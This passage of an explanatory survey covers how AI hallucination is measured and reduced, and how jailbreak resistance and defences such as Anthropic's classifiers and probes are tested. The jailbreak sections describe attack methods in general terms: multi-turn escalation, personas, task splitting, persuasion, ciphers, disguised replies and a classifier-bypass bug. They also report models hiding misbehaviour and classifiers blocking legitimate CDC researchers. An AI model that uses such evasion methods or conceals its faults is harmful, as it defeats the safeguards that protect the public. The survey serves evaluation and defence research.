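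Carbon's accuracy also cannot be much above 65%, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top net scores on the leaderboard, the lowest of them 64. Carbon must have abstained, or given only a partial answer, on between a third and just over half of the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Published or implied hallucination rate |
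|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (older questions) | 65.4% | 22.0% | 25% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (older questions) | 67.2% | 23.8% | 26% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | 79% | about 12% | about 13% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 45% to 65% | at most 2.3% | at most 5% | 4.2% |

Fable 5.2 hallucinates about 14 times as often as Carbon by the published definition. As a share of the answers each model gives, the rates are about 13% for Fable 5.2 and 5% for Carbon. Carbon's answers are still more trustworthy, but Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly. A lawyer who will rely on an answer without checking it might prefer Carbon, while a researcher who checks everything might prefer Fable 5.2.

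The hallucination rate can exaggerate a change, as it did for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1's rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, because it attempted more questions. But as a share of all questions, its errors and right answers rose by the same amount, less than two percentage points, so its net score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* similarly attributes Opus 5's rate of 50% to the model answering more often when it is unsure.

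In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first and attributed this to its low hallucination rate. Gemini 3 Pro then overtook it because it was more accurate, despite a high hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's next version reduced that rate by 38 percentage points. Gemini 4 reduced it much further.

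Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, second to Fable 5.2 for accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, the third of which has a rate of 8%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike GPT-5-mini the year before, GPT-6 Astra combined more abstention with higher accuracy, which rose by 4 points.

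OpenAI's own figures for those two models were far lower. On launch day, its announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed these to 2% and 9.4% by late afternoon. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. The change increased the reported improvement from threefold to nearly fivefold. A model cannot have rates of both 2% and 51% on the same measure, so OpenAI must have used easier questions, a different denominator, or both. Its figures are useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, but not with competitors' models.

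Developers now have more reason to care about abstention than when Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, and the hallucination rate a 5% weight. With those weights, Fable 5.1 would gain 0.18 points over Fable 5 for accuracy and lose 0.45 for hallucination. Wrong guesses therefore lower a model's score on the index, although the other 85% of the score comes from other tests.

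### Supplied documents and long answers

A different kind of test gives the model a text and checks whether its reply stays within that text. Vectara, a search software company, asks models to summarise documents and uses an automated checker to look for unsupported claims. Voss quotes Vectara's July 2026 hallucination rates as 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and smaller model.

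Doing well on Vectara's test and knowing when to abstain seem to be separate abilities. CodingFleet, a software vendor, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 12.0% on Vectara's test, worse than GPT-5.5's 9.3%, but had the second-highest net score on AA-Omniscience, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may be because summarising requires little stored knowledge, and a model that knows more can add more that isn't in the document. CodingFleet also reports that models hallucinate two to three times as often in their reasoning modes. CodingFleet is interpreting other companies' tests, so its claims are better treated as leads to check than as measurements.

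Professional work is harder to check because the source material may run to thousands of pages. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test from the company Harvey, models carry out 120 tasks in 24 areas of law. Three AI judges compare the work with the source documents, and work that contains one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it passes every other check.

Many tests of professional work are less strict. In AA-Briefcase, which gives models business projects with thousands of files, the judges for the pass-or-fail criteria see only the finished work. They are instructed to check whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so an invented citation in the right format could pass. The judges in GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, do not see the documents either. They can catch a wrong figure if a criterion mentions it, but are unlikely to notice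 a false detail that no criterion covers. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model's reports are free of hallucinations.

Long answers are also harder to test because one reply may contain dozens of claims. FActScore, a test from 2023, splits a biography into separate facts and checks each against Wikipedia. The measured error rate depends heavily on whether the tester counts claims or replies. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a reply with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

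### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can reduce wrong answers by helping a model to be right more often or by getting it to abstain when it would be wrong. The most direct way to get a model to abstain is to change the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable reward r for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability q earns an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points by answering, so answering earns more than abstaining only if q is greater than (1 + r)/2.

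They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions each and tested them on about 100. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I don't know". Qwen's results follow the formula fairly well:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence at which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
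| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options did as well on average, and neither model abstained. Only the highest reward for abstaining made Qwen's errors much rarer than before training, but it removed as many right answers as wrong ones, 17 of each per 100 questions.

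Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the measure. The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, would fall from 79% to 20%, but the net score would hardly change, from 38.1 to 37.7. Qwen's abstentions were better targeted than chance, since it abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered wrongly but only 27% of those it had answered correctly. The trained model would be better for a user for whom an error is much worse than no answer.

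Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without severely reducing accuracy, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. With rewards of −0.25 and 0, Qwen gave fewer right answers than before training, and its rate of wrong answers fell by at most 0.3 points, a difference too small to detect with 100 questions. Granite was even harder to adjust. It abstained on 7% of the questions with a reward of −0.25, 78% with a reward of 0, and all of them with a reward of 0.3.

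On the mathematics questions, which were not multiple-choice, Granite never abstained when trained with a reward of −0.25, but it became better at mathematics, with right answers rising from 46% to 66% and wrong ones falling from 54% to 34%. The base model had said "I don't know" so rarely that reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. The researchers therefore first trained Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". Errors then fell to 26%, but right answers fell to 35%. Training it to abstain on the questions it had got wrong worked less well, probably because those made up about 60% of the examples and it learned to abstain too often.

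These models are very small by 2026 standards, and a larger model might judge its own knowledge better. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a developer can reduce the hallucination rate without losing accuracy, but OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, so the reduction cannot be attributed to any one method.

### Search and citation

A search tool lets a model look up facts it doesn't know, so it can replace a wrong answer with a right one instead of giving no answer. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reported that a version of GPT-4o with search scored 90% on SimpleQA, compared with 38% for GPT-4o alone. No other remedy has produced a gain that large. However, SimpleQA suits search unusually well because its question writers had to find web pages that supported the answers.

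Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that search databases of real cases. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, and GPT-4 without search on 43%. Some errors came from the search, which returned cases from the wrong jurisdiction or cases that later rulings had overturned. In others, the tool found the right case but misdescribed it. The models in those tools are now old, but both kinds of error remain possible whenever a model has to choose and interpret its sources.

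Citations help only readers who check them, and they can be wrong too. Voss relays a finding by the marketing firm First Page Sage that citations were wrong more often than answers on the three lowest-ranked platforms in its test. Search also takes time and money, and it exposes the model to instructions planted in web pages.

### Checking a draft answer

A model can also check its own work. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta had a model write a draft, list questions that would test its claims, answer those questions, and then revise the draft. The method relies on models often being more accurate on single questions than on long lists. The 65-billion-parameter Llama model got only about 17% of the names right when asked to list politicians born in a certain city, but it was right about 70% of the time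 when asked where each person was born.

Having the model answer questions to check its draft cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method worked better on biographies, where the share of correct facts rose from 56% to 71% while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That means about half as many false facts and only slightly fewer true ones. In both tasks, the improvement came mostly from deleting claims. The method worked best when the model answered the checking questions without seeing its draft, because otherwise it tended to repeat the draft's mistakes.

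This method adds several rounds of text generation to each answer. A second model could do the checking instead, and it might catch errors that the first model would repeat. But models trained on much the same web text will share some errors, and without a search tool the checker has no information about a fact that is missing from both models' training data.

### Comparing repeated answers

If a model is guessing at a birthday, asking it again will probably produce a different date. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measure of uncertainty in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to the same question and used a language model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The semantic entropy is then:

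−Σ p(C) × ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the probability of the answers in group C, and the sum runs over the groups. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is about 0.33. If each has a different meaning, it is about 2.3. A system can abstain or warn the user when the entropy exceeds a chosen level.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well entropy, measured after grouping answers by meaning, separated right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. A simpler method that did not group answers by meaning scored 69%, and chance would be 50%. The measure is therefore informative but makes many mistakes, and a strict cut-off will also reject some right answers.

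Measuring entropy across sampled answers cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a popular falsehood will repeat it in all ten answers, and the entropy will be 0. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried applies the same idea with less computation, but it lowered accuracy because an unsure model is often right.

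### Training models to report their own faults

In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to write a report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. During training, they rewarded the report only for honesty. Its contents did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model had no reason to hide a fault to protect that reward.

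Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. A confession adds a warning that a user or a piece of software can act on, but it does not reduce hallucinations, because the answer stays the same. The method should work best for faults that the model can recognise, such as ignoring an instruction or making up a figure to fill a gap. A model cannot confess to a wrong date if it has no internal sign that the date is wrong, and the researchers found that missed confessions often came from this kind of genuine confusion.

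Of these methods, search replaces the most wrong answers with right ones, but its effect depends on what it finds. Rewarding abstention and comparing repeated answers mostly lead the model to give no answer where it would have given one, and checking a draft mostly removes claims. Because the methods' errors have different causes, a developer can combine them, for example by searching only when repeated answers disagree.

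### What laboratory tests miss

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers during training can score well without being more reliable in general. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, and when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. The new version excluded all 600 questions that the company had published before, so its public questions were new to everyone at the time, and the comparison shows only that the two sets are equally hard. Evidence of contamination would appear only later, if newer models began to do better on the public set.

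A low rate may also come from a product or setting that few people use. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% comes from its medium effort setting, while its high place in the Intelligence Index comes from its top setting. Anthropic's classifiers pass some of Fable 5's questions to the older Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly scientific ones. The published score therefore measures the mix of two models that a customer would get, not Fable 5 alone.

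The lowest rates are also based on few errors. At most about 70 of Carbon's 3,000 answers were wrong, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded them. A few dozen grading mistakes could change the rate by a percentage point or two, so the order of models with similar rates means little. A low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%, and a model that abstained on everything would have a rate of zero.

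The largest gap is between the test questions and what people ask. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA use difficult questions with one agreed answer, and the model has no search tool. Users ask for advice, plans and explanations, sometimes include a false assumption in the question, and often have search switched on. They also ask about recent events and their own finances, and outside audits of chatbots have found different kinds of error on these topics.

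OpenAI tried to close this gap in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) by testing on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, with search available. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made a major factual error in 4.8% of its replies, compared with 22.0% for o3. The two models were much closer on SimpleQA without search, where the same version of GPT-5 answered 40% of the questions wrongly and o3 46%. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on realistic prompts because the conversations behind it are private.

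## Tests of jailbreak resistance and of the defences

A test of jailbreak resistance starts with a set of forbidden requests. The tester decides how much time, money and feedback the attackers get, chooses a way to grade the replies, and reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the forbidden output. Testers make these choices differently, so two published rates for the same model can differ widely.

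### How a test works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of whether new safety classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks. The researchers chose ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 people took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the ten questions it got the model to answer.

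To grade the replies, the researchers put the same questions to a version of the model with no refusal training, and a language model turned its answers into a checklist of key points for each question. An automated grader counted how many of those points appeared in each reply an attacker obtained. A reply passed if it contained at least half as many points as an average answer from the model without refusal training. For most of the programme, attackers learned which of their replies had passed and could then try once more, which is help that a real attacker without scientific training would not get.

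Some attackers scored well without defeating the safeguards, either by rephrasing a question so innocently that the reply was barely harmful or by obtaining a very long reply that happened to cover many points on the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues think many of the highest-scoring replies were much less useful than those from an unguarded model. Graders can also miss successful attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the automated grader in a later public challenge refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question.

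The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Suppose an attacker tries each of ten requests 100 times and succeeds 20 times in total, always on the same two requests. The success rate is 2% per attempt and 20% per request, and the attacker has no universal jailbreak. Real requests also vary in difficulty. In the HackerOne test, more than 30 reports included answers to the easiest question but only four included answers to the hardest, so a tester who had picked ten questions like the easiest one would have found the system much weaker.

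Testers usually measure a model in one default setting, which may not be the setting people use. Park and colleagues held each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. The prompts described personalities in their main experiments, and they also tried 15 role descriptions of the kind users share. One attack succeeded 14% of the time with no role and between 4% and 64% of the time with a role, depending on the role. In the main experiments, the harmful requests always failed without a jailbreak, whatever the personality, so a tester who sent only plain requests would have seen no difference between the settings.

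### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

The simplest test sends each prompt on a fixed list once and counts the harmful replies. Anyone can repeat it, but it only measures resistance to users who stop after one attempt. Fixed lists also become easier to pass over time, because developers can train a model to resist published attacks without making it resist new ones.

Two researchers at the networking company Cisco compared this kind of test with one in which the attacker could adapt. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They also analysed about 470 multi-turn attacks per model, in which the attacker could reframe a refused request, adopt a persona, split up a task or escalate gradually. These are some of the results:

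| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look about equally safe on single prompts, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Single-prompt attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, yet the two models were at opposite ends of the ranking on multi-turn attacks. A customer who chose a model by its single-prompt score could therefore end up with one that is weak against multi-turn attacks.

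The gap between the two columns is a poor measure of how much adapting helps an attacker, though. An attacker with several turns could open with the best single prompt, so extra turns should never make success less likely. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the multi-turn attacks much better than the single prompts. The two sets of attacks must therefore differ in more than the number of turns, and that difference may also explain part of the rise for Gemini 3 Pro.

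The multi-turn rate could also understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Conley and Chang counted individual attacks, and a conversation contained about five of them, so the share of conversations with at least one success may be higher. But they tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, which might have stopped some attacks.

In July 2026 the press reported the same work as a finding about biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline paired this with a success rate of 88%. That number matches the highest rate in Cisco's May report, which was for one xAI model and covered many kinds of forbidden content,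 so it is not a success rate for biological questions.

### Ordinary persuasion

An attacker may not need any technical skill. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, including a steroid, an opioid and a sedative. Half of the prompts used one of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as an appeal to authority or to a shared identity, and the other half were similar in length, tone and context but without the principle. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

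Persuasion raised the compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment, in which the user first gets the model to grant an easier, related request, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. This technique resembles the gradual escalation that Russinovich and colleagues described.

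The researchers picked substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained, so these rates do not measure how often the models help with drug synthesis in general. Compliance with the control prompts also varied widely, from 19% for one principle's controls to 57% for another's. That range is wider than the effect of any single principle, so the ordinary framing of a question can matter as much as deliberate persuasion.

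All three models reasoned before answering, and their reasoning sometimes referred to the persuasion, as when one model wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, which does not reason first, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant to persuasion. That is plausible, but the earlier experiment also included an easier request, to insult the user, which may explain part of the difference.

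### Dangerous or merely forbidden

A reply can break a developer's rules without helping anyone do harm. In the Wharton experiments, a reply counted as full compliance if it gave a substantive method with specific quantities, temperatures or yields. That scale measures how detailed an answer is, so a detailed procedure that would fail in a laboratory gets the same rating as one that would work.

Cisco's rates mix serious and trivial content. Single prompts succeeded most often for hate speech (28%), profanity (26%) and specialised advice (23%). A model fails the test if it swears against its developer's wishes, though this endangers no one. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 61% of the time for requests about murder and 4% for bomb threats, but each figure comes from 75 attacks or fewer across all the models. Cisco also chose many prompts because they tended to work, so its rates describe a deliberately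 hard test rather than everyday use.

The Next Web reports that specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed some ChatGPT users' conversations about poisons and biological weapons, and judged the information in them dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. These conversations were not part of Cisco's test, so they do not establish how many of its successful jailbreaks were dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues built their test on the argument that an amateur needs detailed and correct answers to nearly every step of a complicated process, because someone without expertise cannot tell which answers are wrong. They illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful attacker, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step independently has a 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is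 a rough guide at best, since steps differ in difficulty and an attacker who gets stuck can look elsewhere. It also applies poorly to experts, who could fill the gaps themselves.

### Refusals, reasoning and partial answers

Refusal training, the oldest defence, works well against plain requests but poorly against good jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues assembled a large set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, keeping only those that worked on a model with no refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only its training as a defence, blocked 14% of them.

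Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its reasoning models in December 2024, teaches a model the safety rules themselves. OpenAI gives a model the written rules and has it reason about which ones apply before it answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the best of the resulting examples, with the rules removed from the prompt so that the model has to recall them. Next, during reinforcement learning, a second model that can see the rules scores the answers. In principle, this helps with both causes that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt identified. A model that reasons first can decode a disguised request and compare it with a rule. It can also decide to refuse before it writes the first word of its reply, where ordinary refusal training has most of its effect.

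Outside tests suggest that reasoning makes models harder to jailbreak, but many attacks still succeed. xAI's customers can run Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on or off, and in Cisco's test, turning it on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. This is only indirect evidence for deliberative alignment, because a model can reason at length without consulting any rules. In the Wharton experiments, persuasion still worked on three models that reasoned first.

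A flat refusal is also a crude response to a question whose answer has both harmless and harmful uses. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training approach that assesses the safety of the reply rather than the request. Training penalises unsafe replies, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe replies for being helpful. A model trained this way can explain in general terms how a hazardous process works without giving the details needed to carry it out. An attacker's cover story should then matter less, because the model is trained to withhold those details whatever reason the attacker gives.

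The method still depends on the model identifying which details are dangerous, and an attacker may be able to combine several safe-looking partial answers into something harmful. Models released after the method was introduced were still vulnerable to attackers who adapted. In Cisco's test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each failed to resist about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

Safe completions also make grading harder. The Wharton researchers recorded partial compliance when a model named the chemicals but withheld key quantities or temperatures. Such a reply could be either a failed refusal or the safe completion OpenAI intended. A grader that counts everything except a flat refusal as a successful attack would penalise a model for using this defence correctly.

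### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs, unlike the defences above, which all change the model itself. They start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

A language model with no refusal training writes requests and replies for each category in these rules, and these examples become training data for the classifier. Other steps translate the examples, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model also generates new attacks. The permitted categories are as important as the forbidden ones because the classifier learns from them what it should not block. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting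 to collect real attacks.

One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate crosses a threshold. Because the system cannot undo a cutoff, training gradually shifts from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. A single false alarm then counts against the classifier, as it would in use.

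The HackerOne participants attacked a prototype of this system for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply. At full detail, no report answered more than five.

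The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted content. Against 5,681 automated attacks that used techniques absent from its training data, it reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

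They also compared the layers on a sample of prompts from the HackerOne test. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with a classifier on the prompt as well, and 0.5% with classifiers on both prompt and reply. The unguarded rate was probably low because attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model often did not supply what they wanted. The sample is therefore a poor test of refusal training, but it is better evidence that the two classifiers catch different attacks.

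Participants in a larger test did find a universal jailbreak. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate feedback from the grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could otherwise have patched them.

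### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that judging the prompt and the reply separately can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a request through harmless-looking text, and others that make the model disguise its reply. The prompt and the reply can each look harmless when the harmful meaning is clear only from reading them together.

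Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads each reply alongside its prompt. This roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious jailbreaks, but it used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read every reply.

To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic split the check into two stages. A small classifier checks everything, and a larger one checks only what the small one flags. The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging, since a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but does not block the user. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the system used less than a fifth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, partly because Anthropic had also made the classifiers more efficient.

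The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe's score is a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Since the model has already computed these, the probe needs thousands of times less computation than even a small separate classifier.

Training the probe was harder than running it. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two exchanges share the same innocent opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token's share of the training penalty:

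wₜ ∝ exp(zₜ / τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, with positive values meaning harmful, and τ was 1. A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore penalised very little for scoring an innocent opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm. The averaging stops one odd token from blocking a conversation.

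The mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes combining the probe with a classifier worthwhile. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Red-teamers tried to get each design to answer eight CBRN questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it led the model to answer more than five of them with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

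| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Classifier computing (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. If the old classifiers still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the new ones would add less than 1%.

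The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on a single high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers had also changed the questions and the rewards between tests. Results also depend on the attackers' skill. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks after considerable effort with automated tools.

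The improvement in false positives is smaller than a comparison with the 2025 figure suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured a rate of 0.073% for the old design themselves. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less often than the final one. These rates include any harmful requests the system correctly blocked, so the share of harmless requests blocked is lower still.

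An average over all traffic can also hide how much some users are affected. The 2025 classifiers raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Blocking one exchange in 2,000 is a serious obstacle if most of those exchanges come from a few thousand biologists, though it would be only a minor nuisance if they were spread randomly across all users.

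### What a jailbroken model can still do

For some time, developers could hope that a successful jailbreak would also make the model less accurate. Many jailbreaks make the model decode a request, play a role or disguise its answer, and this extra work leaves more room for mistakes. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker using either one would have got past the classifiers but received unreliable answers.

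In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the loss of capability caused by jailbreaks, which gives some protection against misuse, was disappearing. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' scores on five multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning, used as stand-ins for harmful tasks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 used a cipher. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting.

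The main reason seems to be that stronger models handle the extra work more easily. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5, and decoding success correlated closely with correct answers. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced the larger models' performance only slightly. More reasoning time also helped Opus 4.6, so the difference between 33.1% and 7.7% is not due only to a better underlying model. This distinction hardly matters to an attacker, because anyone who can use the model can usually turn reasoning on.

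A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a model from a few months earlier. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that, when arguing that a model is safe to release, developers stop relying on the assumption that jailbreaks would make a dangerous model much less capable.

Jailbreaks may still reduce performance on harder work. Across the five models, they lowered scores by about 22% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12% on the one that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, they lowered the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40%. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss in a long project. The researchers also tried ten wordings of each question and kept the best score, which an attacker without an answer key could not do.

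A jailbreak that preserves the model's capability is also useless to an attacker if classifiers block it, and most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current classifiers. However, Zhu and colleagues found that an automated attack defeated the deployed classifiers with almost no loss of capability.

### How long experts need

When nearly every system can be broken eventually, the time it takes is a more informative measure than whether anyone succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and works with developers on their safeguards, measures this time using its own experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The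 UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a change from minutes to several hours.

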